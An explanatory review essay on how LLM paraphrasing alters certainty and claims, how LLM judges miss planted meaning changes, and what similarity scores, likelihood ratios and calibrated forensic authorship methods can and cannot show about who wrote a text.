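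The appendix's results for each instruction support a narrower conclusion than the paper's. On one semantic embedding, grammar edits without feedback moved the essays by 0.010 to 0.013. With feedback, the shifts for Gemini and GPT-5-mini were 0.033 and 0.042, about three times as large. The feedback covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording, so some of the extra movement probably came from following it. On a second embedding, grammar edits by these two models moved the essays by 0.04 and 0.05, compared with 0.24 to 0.35 for the "minimal" rewrites. The choice of instruction clearly made a big difference, but we can't say how large any of these shifts is in absolute terms without a score for unrelated essays.

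The students' revisions are also an odd standard for judging whether meaning survived, because the students changed their content on purpose. One draft in the appendix opens with a car crash, weighs both sides and says the writer is wary of automatic cars and wouldn't buy one. In the revision, the student argues that "we should not popularize self-driven cars" and adds a paragraph about lost jobs. The argument changed substantially, but most of the original sentences remain word for word. The *PTEB* tests suggested that new wording can move a semantic embedding even when the meaning stays the same. The small shifts for the students and the large ones for the models may therefore partly reflect how much each reworded.

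GPT-5-mini's versions of this essay change its content in several ways. When asked to revise the draft, the model turned a slippery road into an icy one and blamed the crash partly on "a momentary lapse of attention", although the draft never says what caused it. It also had the writer "support the continued development" of self-driving technology, which the draft doesn't do. The "minimal" rewrite added that the accident "has haunted me", a feeling the student never mentioned. The grammar edit changed much less. It kept the facts of the crash and the refusal to buy a self-driving car, but it added a closing sentence and turned the statement that such cars "would be electric" into a condition.

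Grammar edits can even reverse a writer's claim. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". Claude Haiku's grammar edit changed the first statement to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which no longer fits the conclusion. The edit also dropped "perhaps" and added that the transition will last until production costs fall.

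Most of the objections to the experiment don't apply to this example. The instruction was to fix grammar, and anyone can see the change by comparing the two passages, without an embedding or a student's revision. The changes in pronouns and vocabulary are also real, but they are mostly evidence about style unless someone checks how each lost pronoun affected the meaning. Abdulhai and colleagues report that models frequently changed a writer's conclusion even when asked for minimal or grammar edits, but they give examples rather than an error rate.

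Their third study compares peer reviews written by people and by LLMs for the same papers at a machine learning conference. The LLM reviews put less weight on clarity and more on reproducibility. They also gave higher scores, averaging 4.43 against 4.13 for the human reviews. That is a difference of 0.3 points, although the paper's abstract reports a full point. Because the LLMs were writing reviews rather than rewording them, these results don't show how rewording by an LLM changes a review.

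### How often certainty changes

Other studies from 2026 do give error rates, mostly for changes in certainty. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five LLMs paraphrase 397 single-sentence scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, judged whether the original or the paraphrase expressed more certainty, without being told which was which. It judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted contradictory verdicts as no change.

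Depending on the model, paraphrasing changed the certainty of 37.5% to 64% of the scientific findings and 24% to 38% of the radiology sentences. One radiology report listed a chronic lung disease among the possible explanations for an abnormality, but Qwen3's paraphrase attributed the abnormality to the disease. Across paraphrasing and two other tasks (rewriting findings as news and simplifying radiology for patients), Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3 raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. In the radiology sentences, however, Llama 3.3 lowered certainty more often than it raised it.

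These rates depend on a fine judgment. When 129 people compared 240 of the pairs, they agreed only weakly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25. GPT-5.4-mini matched the average human view better than a typical individual did, so it was a reasonable judge, but it must have counted many changes that some readers would dispute. The study didn't have people paraphrase the same sentences, so the nearest comparison is with journalists, whose news versions of the findings differed in certainty 23.9% of the time, compared with 44% to 75% for the LLMs' news versions.

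Telling the models to preserve certainty, keep the meaning and add no unsupported content reduced the average rate of certainty changes in scientific paraphrases only from 50.6% to 40.1%. Increases and decreases in certainty became about equally common, so the instructions removed the bias towards confidence but left most of the individual errors.

Larger models weren't consistently better either. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 56% of findings when rewriting them as news, compared with 75% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, but GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than its smallest version.

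When the scientific findings were paraphrased repeatedly, most of the change came in the first round, as it did for style in the Ship of Theseus experiment. But in the radiology sentences, Claude Haiku had raised the certainty of 20% after one round and 40% after five. Radiology reports contain about three times as many expressions of uncertainty per word, so later rounds may have had more of them left to remove.

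Doctors and patients act on these expressions. A report of "possible pneumonia" may lead to another scan, while "pneumonia" may lead straight to treatment. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) collected 1,200 clinical documents containing 9,184 findings with a stated level of certainty. They had three LLMs rewrite the documents in plain language for patients.

Only 33% to 48% of the findings appeared in the rewrites. Of those, 34% to 39% kept their original level of certainty, and 43% to 45% became definite statements. An instruction to preserve uncertainty raised the share that kept their level to between 43% and 48%. BERTScore was about 82% in every condition, so it didn't reflect the loss of uncertainty. When asked directly how certain a phrase was, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the right level 78% of the time, so misunderstanding the phrases can't explain all of its rewriting errors.

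The losses may be somewhat exaggerated because Du and colleagues matched findings automatically, using medical vocabulary and a list of 91 expressions of certainty. A rewrite that expresses doubt in words not on the list could count as definite, and "a chest infection" may not match "pneumonia". Two reviewers with medical backgrounds checked 891 of the extracted findings and judged 82% correct on average. Even with a sizeable matching error, the models would still have presented many tentative findings as definite.

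Published writing shows a similar trend. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that words such as "may" and "possibly" became 22.8% less frequent in machine learning abstracts after LLMs arrived, falling from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. The cause could be LLM editing or changes in the research itself.

### When the request calls for caution

LLMs don't always make writers sound more certain. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 77 paragraphs from computer science papers that predate ChatGPT. They asked each model to revise a paragraph so it would hold up under peer review. Another LLM then listed the original authors' claims and recorded what happened to each one.

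GPT-6 Astra weakened or narrowed 38% of the claims and retracted another 7.9%. Claude Opus 5.5 weakened or narrowed 12% and retracted 0.4%. The effect was larger when a model revised the paragraph in response to its own critical review. After one round of this, three recent GPT models retracted 11% to 25% of the claims. In one case, the original paragraph said that the authors' network "has better stability properties", and the reworded version said that they didn't claim this.

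When the researchers asked only for polishing, the models weakened or narrowed 3% to 11% of the claims and added almost no new qualifications. When the researchers asked for scientific accuracy without mentioning reviewers, most of the caution returned. The models seem to have treated a request to check the claims as allowing changes to them, which is reasonable in editing but not in paraphrasing.

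Some of the changes were improvements. Two PhD students compared 58 claims with the full papers, focusing on those that GPT-6 Astra appeared to have retracted when asked to address a reviewer's likely concerns. They agreed that 28 of its changes were justified and 10 were unnecessary. The qualifications the models added were less often justified. Of the 60 the students checked, they agreed that 36 were redundant, 16 justified and three wrong. A justified correction makes a paper more accurate, but the rewrite is still a bad paraphrase because it says something the author didn't.

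### Why studies reach different conclusions

Other studies have found that LLM rewrites preserve the core content. The table compares results from one of them with results from the studies of certainty and claims.

| Study | Request | What counted as a change | Share changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jangra and de Wynter | Rewrite a text, in four languages | Less than the top human rating for content | 6–16% of rewrites |
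| Liao and colleagues | Polish a paragraph | A weaker or narrower claim | 3–11% of claims |
| Liao and colleagues | Revise for peer review | A weaker, narrower or retracted claim | 46% of claims (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Belem and colleagues | Paraphrase a radiology sentence | Any change in certainty | 24–38% of sentences |
| Belem and colleagues | Paraphrase a scientific finding | Any change in certainty | 38–64% of sentences |
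| Du and colleagues | Rewrite for patients | Any change in the level of certainty | 61–66% of the findings kept |

The task explains part of the spread. The two rows for Liao and colleagues use the same paragraphs and the same definition of a weaker claim, so the large difference between them comes mostly from the task. The type of text matters too, because a rewrite can only drop words like "possibly" from text that contains them.

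The standard of sameness matters at least as much. A reader who wants the gist would accept either "The crack had probably widened" or "the crack had widened", but by Belem and colleagues' standard, dropping "probably" changes the meaning. A rewrite can therefore meet one standard and fail the other. Four PhD students read two GPT-6 Astra versions of published paragraphs, one polished and one revised to meet a reviewer's concerns. They answered every comprehension question about both correctly, but rated the authors' certainty at 4.35 out of 5 in the polished versions and 3.38 in the revised ones.

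Researchers don't agree on whether certainty belongs to style or content. *Style over Substance?* (2026), a study of bias in LLM peer review, has a model rewrite papers in a more confident style. It instructs the model to use more certain expressions "where the original meaning permits", but not to "alter the substantive strength or scope of the scientific claims." A model can follow both instructions if confidence is only a matter of tone. But if it makes a paper more confident by changing "suggests" to "shows", Belem and colleagues would count that as a change in certainty, and most scientists would probably agree.

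Some measures can't detect these changes. Sourati and colleagues found that 87% of their rewrites had a cosine similarity above 0.95, but dropping "probably" barely changes this score. LLM judges can notice the missing word and still approve the rewrite. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, made one change to each of 80 passages, such as replacing "roughly 1.5 percent water" with "exactly 1.5 percent". Another LLM then reworded the rest of each passage but copied the altered sentence exactly. Four LLM judges decided whether each version preserved the original meaning, and they should have rejected every version.

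| Judge | Approved with only the planted change | Approved after a full rewrite | Approved after a full rewrite, with a checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |

The judges were much more likely to accept the same error when the text around it had also been reworded. DeepSeek rejected a passage in which "often" had become "always", then approved the full rewrite containing the same change, which it called "minor". Of the 24 rewrites that Kaliutau reviewed, 20 also contained other possible changes of meaning, which gave the judges even more reason to reject them.

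With the checklist, the judges had to check every factual claim, qualification and expression of frequency, among other things. Three of the four judges caught nearly all the planted changes when they used it. But the only acceptable versions in the test were original passages with a heading added, so it's unclear how many faithful paraphrases judges using the checklist would reject.

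## What a similarity score can show about authorship

Suppose a newspaper columnist prints Rewrite A without mentioning the resident. Readers might ask whether the sentence came from the resident's complaint, who chose its words, and whose idea it expresses. The sentence could have come from the complaint and express the resident's idea in words chosen by the columnist's chatbot. One similarity score can't answer all three questions, because each needs different evidence.

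| Question | Useful evidence | Other explanations to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Was this text derived from that one? | Shared details and mistakes, the order of the points, dates, whether the writer had seen the other text | Both writers used the same source, such as a council press release |
| Who chose the words? | Known writing by several possible authors, drafts, edit histories | The texts share a topic or register, or an LLM edited them |
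| Whose ideas are they? | Dated notes, earlier publications, citations, witnesses | Two people had the same idea independently |

Asking the writer may not settle who chose the words. *Authorship Drift* (2026), a study of writing with LLMs, cites earlier research in which people's claims of authorship differed from their measured contributions.

### What a text-matching percentage counts

Many universities and publishers check submissions with text-matching software, which looks for passages that also occur in web pages, publications or earlier student work and reports the share of the submission that matches.

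A program that counts only runs of at least eight matching words would score Near-copy B at 68%, because B shares a run of 13 words with the resident's complaint. It would score Rewrite A at 0%, because A shares at most five words in a row with the complaint. But a columnist who prints Rewrite A as their own has taken the resident's argument, date and price without credit. One who prints Near-copy B in quotation marks under the resident's name has given credit, though the quotation has the wrong month.

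A 2,000-word essay with 300 words of properly marked quotations and 200 words of references could score 25% without any plagiarism, while an essay that paraphrases an uncited book from start to finish could score close to 0%.

An examiner can use a similarity percentage to decide where to look. The examiner still has to open each match and check whether the writer cited it, whether the words are a stock phrase, and which text came first, since the match is the same whoever copied from whom.

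### Finding the source of a rewritten paper

Software can often trace a paraphrase to its source even when few long runs of words survive. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this at PAN, a series of text forensics competitions. The organisers used four LLMs to generate new papers, each combining two to four real scientific papers. They selected 200 of the generated papers, and six teams tried to find the sources of each among 100,000 papers.

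The best system put an average of 85% of a paper's true sources in its top ten results, and its first result was nearly always a true source. It searched one sentence at a time, using both shared words and embeddings. A standard word-matching method that gives extra weight to rare words found 58% of the sources, while an embedding model alone found 45%. Greiner-Petter and colleagues think word matching did well because technical terms often remain after heavy paraphrasing. Terms such as the name of a particle have few alternatives, whereas a phrase like "we show" can easily become "our results indicate".

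These figures are probably higher than they would be in practice, because the organisers preferred papers that still contained recoverable traces of their sources. A search also ranks something first even when there is no source to find. Every test paper had real sources in the collection, so the competition doesn't show how often such a system would suggest a convincing source for an original paper.

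Even when someone has given a paper to an LLM, the output may contain none of it. None of the systems found a source for one of the 200 papers, which was about digital health tools and mental well-being. Its supposed sources included a paper about turning stories into videos and another about image recognition, but the model had apparently used neither and made everything up. The organisers also produced 543 papers with less control over what the model kept, and questioned whether some of them contained enough source material to count as plagiarism.

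### Who should get the credit

The resident worked out that the council could have fixed the bridge in March for £40,000. Rewording the complaint adds nothing to that point, so there is a strong case for crediting the resident. If rewording were enough to earn credit, anyone could claim a discovery by running it through a paraphraser. Academic writers are expected to cite the source of an idea even when none of the original words remain.

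The best argument for crediting the paraphraser with the new wording is that otherwise the original author has to answer for claims they didn't make. Whoever wrote Rewrite A chose "failed to repair" and "It is unclear why", which the resident never wrote. An LLM can change much more than that. In Liao and colleagues' peer-review test, GPT-6 Astra weakened, narrowed or retracted 46% of the claims.

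A paraphrased text can be credited to both its original writer and whoever reworded it, just as a translated novel credits its author for the story and its translator for the words.

Tripto and colleagues labelled each paraphrase first with its original author and then with its paraphraser. They argue, sensibly, that who counts as the author depends on the purpose. They would credit the original author where content matters most, as in science, and the paraphraser where style matters most, as in detecting AI-written text. They also suggest a measure of how well a paraphrase preserves authorship, with a threshold beyond which the author changes. Such a threshold might help decide whose style a text has, but it can't show who deserves credit for the ideas.

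One argument for treating the paraphraser as the author draws on Roland Barthes's essay *The Death of the Author*, which treats a finished text as independent of its writer's intentions. This view weakens the original writer's authority over the text, but it doesn't obviously give that authority to a person who rewords it.

Copyright law's distinction between idea and expression mostly favours the person who rewords a text, although it is cited in support of the original author. The law protects the way someone expresses an idea but not the idea itself, so an author whose ideas reappear in wholly new wording usually has no copyright claim. A close paraphrase can still infringe if it keeps enough of the original's selection and arrangement of material. Plagiarism and infringement can occur separately. A student who restates a theory without citing it may plagiarise without infringing copyright.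 Reprinting a recent novel under its author's name but without permission is infringement, though not plagiarism.

Academic policies tend to treat rewording as a kind of assistance. Under the Association for Computational Linguistics policy that Tripto and colleagues describe, authors didn't have to disclose tools that helped only with language, such as spell checkers. In its declaration on generative AI, the 2026 PAN overview states that its authors used Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT only for language editing and help with code, reviewed the results, and take responsibility for the paper. Greiner-Petter and colleagues point out that AI-generated text isn't in itself a sign of misconduct, since many researchers now use LLMs legitimately to polish their writing.

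### Thresholds and two kinds of error

When the dispute is about who chose the words, an investigator can compare the text with known writing by each possible author. To reach a decision from the similarity scores, someone must set a threshold, such as treating any pair of texts that scores above 0.80 as the work of one person.

Every threshold allows two kinds of error. A false match treats texts by different people as the work of one author, and a false exclusion treats texts by one author as the work of different people. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false exclusions. The right balance depends on how the result will be used. A historian looking for letters worth reading can tolerate many false matches, but a single false match could lead an employer looking for a whistleblower to punish an innocent person.

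The threshold also throws away information. Scores of 0.81 and 0.99 both count as matches, although the second is usually stronger evidence.

### One author among 1,000 people

Suppose 1,000 people could have written an anonymous letter and one of them did. A test flags 90% of same-author pairs and 1% of different-author pairs. An investigator compares the letter with writing by each of the 1,000 people, and the test flags one of them, Alex.

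With error rates like these, it is tempting to conclude that Alex almost certainly wrote the letter. But the test should flag about ten of the 999 innocent people, and it has a 90% chance of flagging the author. The probability that a flagged person is the author is therefore

0.9 / (0.9 + 9.99) = 0.083

or about 8%. The test has still helped, because Alex's probability was only 0.1% before.

The likelihood ratio separates the strength of the test from the number of suspects. It is the probability of the evidence if the person wrote the text, divided by the probability of the same evidence if someone else did:

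LR = 0.90 / 0.01 = 90

We update the odds by multiplying them by this ratio. The odds that Alex was the author were 1 to 999 before the test and are 90 to 999 after it, which again gives a probability of 8%. If other evidence had already narrowed the list to ten equally likely people, the odds would go from 1 to 9 to 90 to 9, and the probability would be 91%.

A likelihood ratio of 90 means that a flag is 90 times as likely if Alex wrote the letter as if someone else did. It doesn't mean that Alex is 90 times as likely to be the author as not, because that also depends on the other evidence in the case, which a linguist may know nothing about. The linguist can report the ratio and leave the court to combine it with that evidence.

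A negative result also has a likelihood ratio. The test is negative for 10% of authors and 99% of other people, so the ratio is 0.10/0.99, or about 0.1. A negative result cuts the odds that someone is the author to about a tenth of what they were, but it doesn't rule them out.

### How linguists calibrate likelihood ratios

An authorship program usually produces a similarity score rather than a likelihood ratio. A cosine similarity of 0.8 has no fixed value as evidence, because the same score may be common among unrelated emails and rare among unrelated novels. *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* describes how linguists usually convert such scores into likelihood ratios.

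1. Collect pairs of texts that resemble the disputed text and the known writing, including both same-author and different-author pairs.
2. Run the program on every pair.
3. Fit a logistic regression, which finds the values of α and β that best convert a score x into the logarithm of a likelihood ratio: log LR = α + βx.
4. Test the conversion on other pairs, then apply it to the disputed text.

Calibrated likelihood ratios should match how often pairs of texts actually share an author, just as it should rain on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. If a test set has equally many same-author and different-author pairs, about 90 out of every 91 pairs with a ratio of 90 should have the same author.

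Without calibration, the scores can be absurd. The study used LambdaG, a program that compares how well a disputed text fits a candidate's grammar with how well it fits other people's. On the study's scale, a score of 4 should mean that the text is 10,000 times as likely if the candidate wrote it as if someone else did, and a score of 50 would mean a likelihood ratio of 1 followed by 50 zeros. Many raw scores were between 50 and 100, and the highest was 3,322.

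The researchers attribute this partly to LambdaG treating every occurrence of a habit as new evidence. Counting this way also makes it vulnerable to impersonation. Jamie Starbuck, whose case they discuss, had noticed that his wife Debbie often used semicolons, and when he wrote messages in her name, he used even more than she did. A program that counts each semicolon separately could treat the extra ones as even stronger evidence that Debbie wrote the messages.

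To measure the quality of the ratios, the study uses the log-likelihood-ratio cost:

Cllr = ½ [ average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-author pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) over different-author pairs ]

A program that always reports a likelihood ratio of 1, which favors neither side, has a log-likelihood-ratio cost of 1. A ratio of 90 counts as 0.016 in the average for same-author pairs if the texts share an author, but as 6.5 in the average for different-author pairs if they don't. Confident mistakes therefore raise the cost sharply. The cost isn't an error rate, and researchers have no agreed standard for a good value.

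The table gives LambdaG's cost after calibration on seven of the collections.

| Texts | Cost (Cllr) |
|---|---|
| Chat logs | 0.22 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.30 |
| Blog posts | 0.41 |
| Enron emails | 0.52 |
| Yelp reviews | 0.71 |
| News articles | 0.81 |
| Academic papers | 0.89 |

Even well-tested software provides little information about who wrote an academic paper, at least in this collection, where texts by one author could be several years apart. The chat logs gave the best result despite being among the shortest texts, probably because people type in such individual ways when they chat, so length can't explain how the kinds of text ranked. Length does matter within one kind of text. For text messages, 100 words or word parts of known writing gave costs above 0.9 whichever way the researchers converted the scores, and the results tended to improve with more text.

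Calibration also needs suitable data, which can be hard to find. A linguist with a threatening letter is unlikely to have hundreds of other threatening letters by known authors. The researchers had only 40 calibration pairs for one email collection, and the standard method sometimes gave ratios with an error score above 1, which is worse than having no ratio at all. They also tried shrinking the raw score according to how repetitive the disputed text was, which needs no calibration pairs. This did at least as well as the standard method in 45% of tests, and more often when the texts were short.

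### Topic and genre

Error rates measured on one kind of text may be badly wrong for another. *Grammar as a behavioral biometric* (Nini, Halvani and colleagues, 2024) describes an example from an earlier study by Halvani, which tested the impostors method on chat logs. This method accepts a candidate as the author only if the disputed text is consistently closer to the candidate's writing than to texts by other people, the "impostors". It made the right decision 92% of the time when the impostors were also chat logs, 74% when they were blogs, and 54%, barely better than guessing, when they were business emails or academic articles.

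Changing the comparison texts raised the error rate from 8% to 46%, probably because almost any two chat logs resemble each other more than either resembles an academic article. In that case, the method detects shared genre rather than shared authorship.

Topic can mislead in the same way, because the character sequences that the impostors method usually counts also depend on a text's subject. One remedy is to replace topic words with their parts of speech, so that "the cow jumped over the moon" becomes "the N V over the N". Nini and colleagues describe tests by Halvani and Graner in which this clearly helped for texts from different domains but often lowered accuracy for texts from the same domain. Some of the original accuracy within a domain had probably depended on topic.

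Programs can rely on such shortcuts even in competitions about style. In another PAN task, programs must find where the author changes in a document. Bevendorff (2026), in *Overview of PAN 2026*, announced new test sets made from fan fiction, which differ in how similar the passages are in topic and style. *Multi-author style detection with stylistic embeddings* (2026) reports that performance then dropped significantly on the medium and hard sets, although the training set was much larger than in 2025. It suggests that programs may have done well on the 2025 texts by learning to spot transition words instead of changes of style.

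### Shared courses in 319 student posts

A November 2026 study by Li, Xu and colleagues, *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting*, shows how much topic can contribute to an apparent match in style. They compared 319 forum posts by 30 university students with one another, which gave 1,567 pairs by the same student and 49,154 by different students. They used a t-statistic to measure how well four models separated the two groups. This statistic is larger when two averages are further apart relative to their uncertainty.

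| Model | Type | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|
| StyleDistance | Style embedding | 34.7 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | Semantic embedding | 30.3 |
| CISR | Style embedding | 26.0 |
| Coh-Metrix | List of language features | 25.5 |

The semantic model came second, ahead of a model trained to recognise style. Li and colleagues attribute this mainly to the students' courses. A student tends to post several times in the same course, so two posts by one student are often about the same subject. Li and colleagues argue that StyleDistance came first because it also detects differences in style. That is plausible, but its embeddings also carry some information about content, so part of its lead could come from the courses.

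Courses can influence style as well as subject. When Li and colleagues grouped a larger set of posts from the same university by style, one group consisted of replies with a greeting, some praise and exactly two numbered questions. This format looks more like an instructor's assignment than a habit many students happened to share.

The t-statistics are also large mainly because there are so many pairs. If the similarity scores follow bell curves of equal width, the StyleDistance result implies that the averages for same-student and different-student pairs are only about 0.9 standard deviations apart. A threshold that flagged 1% of different-student pairs would then catch about 8% of same-student pairs, giving a likelihood ratio of roughly 8. To catch 90% of same-student pairs, the threshold would have to flag about 65% of different-student pairs. This is a rough calculation for pairs of single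 posts, and pooling several posts by each student should help. Still, it shows that a real comparison of short texts can be much less accurate than the invented test that flagged Alex.

### One writer's different styles

One person's texts wouldn't all look alike even if topic were perfectly controlled. Many programs represent an author by a single average style. If someone writes chatty comments and formal reports, that average can fall between the two and resemble neither. *Consistent yet Contextual* (Yadav, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) covers 40,000 writers of Reddit comments, novels, mailing-list emails and Wikipedia contributions. Its model could give each writer up to seven styles, and it used the number that best fitted other texts by the same person.

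Only 21% of authors were best described by one style. Another 61% needed two to four, and 18% needed five or more. Allowing for several styles per author made authors easier to identify with all six style measures tested. Some of these styles may partly be topics, but the improvement was also large with embeddings designed to ignore topic.

Yadav and colleagues then tested when people's writing is most recognisably their own. For Reddit users who posted in only a few communities, the model gave the true author an average probability of about 0.85. The probability fell quickly as the number of communities rose, perhaps because people adapt to each community or because their topics vary more. In novels, authors were easiest to recognise around the middle and hardest at the beginning and end, where the researchers think conventions leave less freedom.

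Style also changes with time. Comments and emails became much harder to attribute within two years of the texts used to train the model. A model trained on the same authors' newer writing could recognise other texts from that period, so their style had changed without becoming less consistent. However, in 956 pairs of emails and replies, people didn't noticeably adopt the style of the person they were answering.

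An investigator who compares an anonymous email with a suspect's five-year-old essays could wrongly exclude the true author. Yadav and colleagues advise against using the technology in high-stakes cases without substantial human oversight.

### When the true author isn't on the list

Authorship attribution chooses from a list of candidates. If the true author isn't on the list, a program with no "none of these" option will always pick someone who didn't write the text.

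Authorship verification is safer in principle, because it considers each candidate separately and can reject them all. In Burrows's test, Delta could usually reject them all, but that test used long poems, and it is harder to reject all 1,000 candidates than a short list. With a false-match rate of 1%, the invented test would flag about ten of the 1,000 people even if none had written the letter.

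Doubt about whether the list includes the author also reduces the probability that a flagged person wrote the text. If there is a 50% chance that the author is among the 1,000, the probability that Alex is the author after being flagged falls from 8% to about 4%. The likelihood ratio is still 90, because the test hasn't changed.

### When several candidates use an LLM

LLM editing can increase both kinds of error. It makes false exclusions more likely by removing the author's habits. Malik and Awan found this effect with both LUAR and a program that uses surface features of the text. By their index, heavy rewriting reduced that program's ability to identify authors by 38.5 points for bloggers, 28.7 for Enron employees and 10.0 for Reuters journalists. Grammar-only edits had a much smaller effect.

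False matches become more likely if several candidates use similar models. LLM drafts tend to stay alike even after different people edit them, as they did in Baumler and colleagues' experiment. An investigator who compared a letter with a suspect's emails, all edited from LLM drafts, could therefore mistake the model's style for the suspect's.

No one seems to have measured how these effects combine in a real investigation, but small changes in the error rates would matter a lot. Suppose that, after LLM editing, the invented test flagged 60% of same-author pairs instead of 90%, and 5% of different-author pairs instead of 1%. The test's likelihood ratio would fall from 90 to 12, and the probability that Alex is the author would be about 1%. An investigator who still used the old error rates would overstate the strength of the evidence by a factor of more than seven.

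*Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) recommends treating AI involvement as a competing explanation and testing methods on texts of the same genre. In Alex's case, the linguist would also have to ask how likely the match would be if a colleague had written the letter with the LLM Alex uses. The paper also advises linguists to report a degree of AI involvement, with a margin of uncertainty, instead of labelling a text as human or AI. Reporting a degree suits edited writing better, although the paper notes that current methods perform poorly on heavily edited texts.

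### Rewriting to protect privacy

The loss of personal style can also help protect privacy. Universities often can't share student posts with researchers, even after removing the names. Li and colleagues developed a system in which an LLM rewrites each post, keeping the content but making it sound like a typical post by students with a similar style. This is meant to preserve what researchers want to study while making the individual harder to recognise.

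They tested it on three collections much larger than the 319 posts. Someone trying to identify the students had other posts by every candidate and used LUAR to rank the candidates. The table shows how many times better than random the ranking was, and the average semantic similarity between the original posts and the rewrites.

| Posts | Candidates | Original posts | Rewritten posts | Semantic similarity |
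|---|---|---|---|---|
| University forums | 6,231 | 70 | 35 | 0.87 |
| Stanford online courses | 10,626 | 200 | 88 | 0.85 |
| Stack Exchange questions | 5,702 | 124 | 55 | 0.86 |

Rewriting cut the advantage over random ranking by half or slightly more, but left it far above 1, the level of chance. A large multiple doesn't mean that LUAR usually found the right student, because a random ranking of 6,231 candidates has a mean reciprocal rank of only about 0.0015, and 70 times that is about 0.1.

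It is less clear how well the meaning survived. Li and colleagues don't report the similarity of unrelated posts, so a score of 0.87 is hard to interpret. Classifiers trained on the rewrites scored at most 1.8 points lower than those trained on the originals at classifying a post's subject, its level of thinking or how confused the student was. Those broad properties evidently survived, but the researchers didn't check whether individual facts did.

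A simpler paraphrasing method hid authors better on all three collections, and its semantic similarity scores were at least as high. But its rewrites sounded less like the original posts, which matters to researchers who study how students write.

Neither method did much to hide what the students were writing about. Li and colleagues also searched for each author only among people with a similar general style, using a semantic model as well as LUAR. Rewriting the text with their system reduced the semantic model's advantage over random ranking by only 3% to 10%, and the semantic model was then better than LUAR at finding the author in all three collections. However thoroughly an LLM rewords a student's question, the student may still be easy to find if nobody else is asking about the same experiment.
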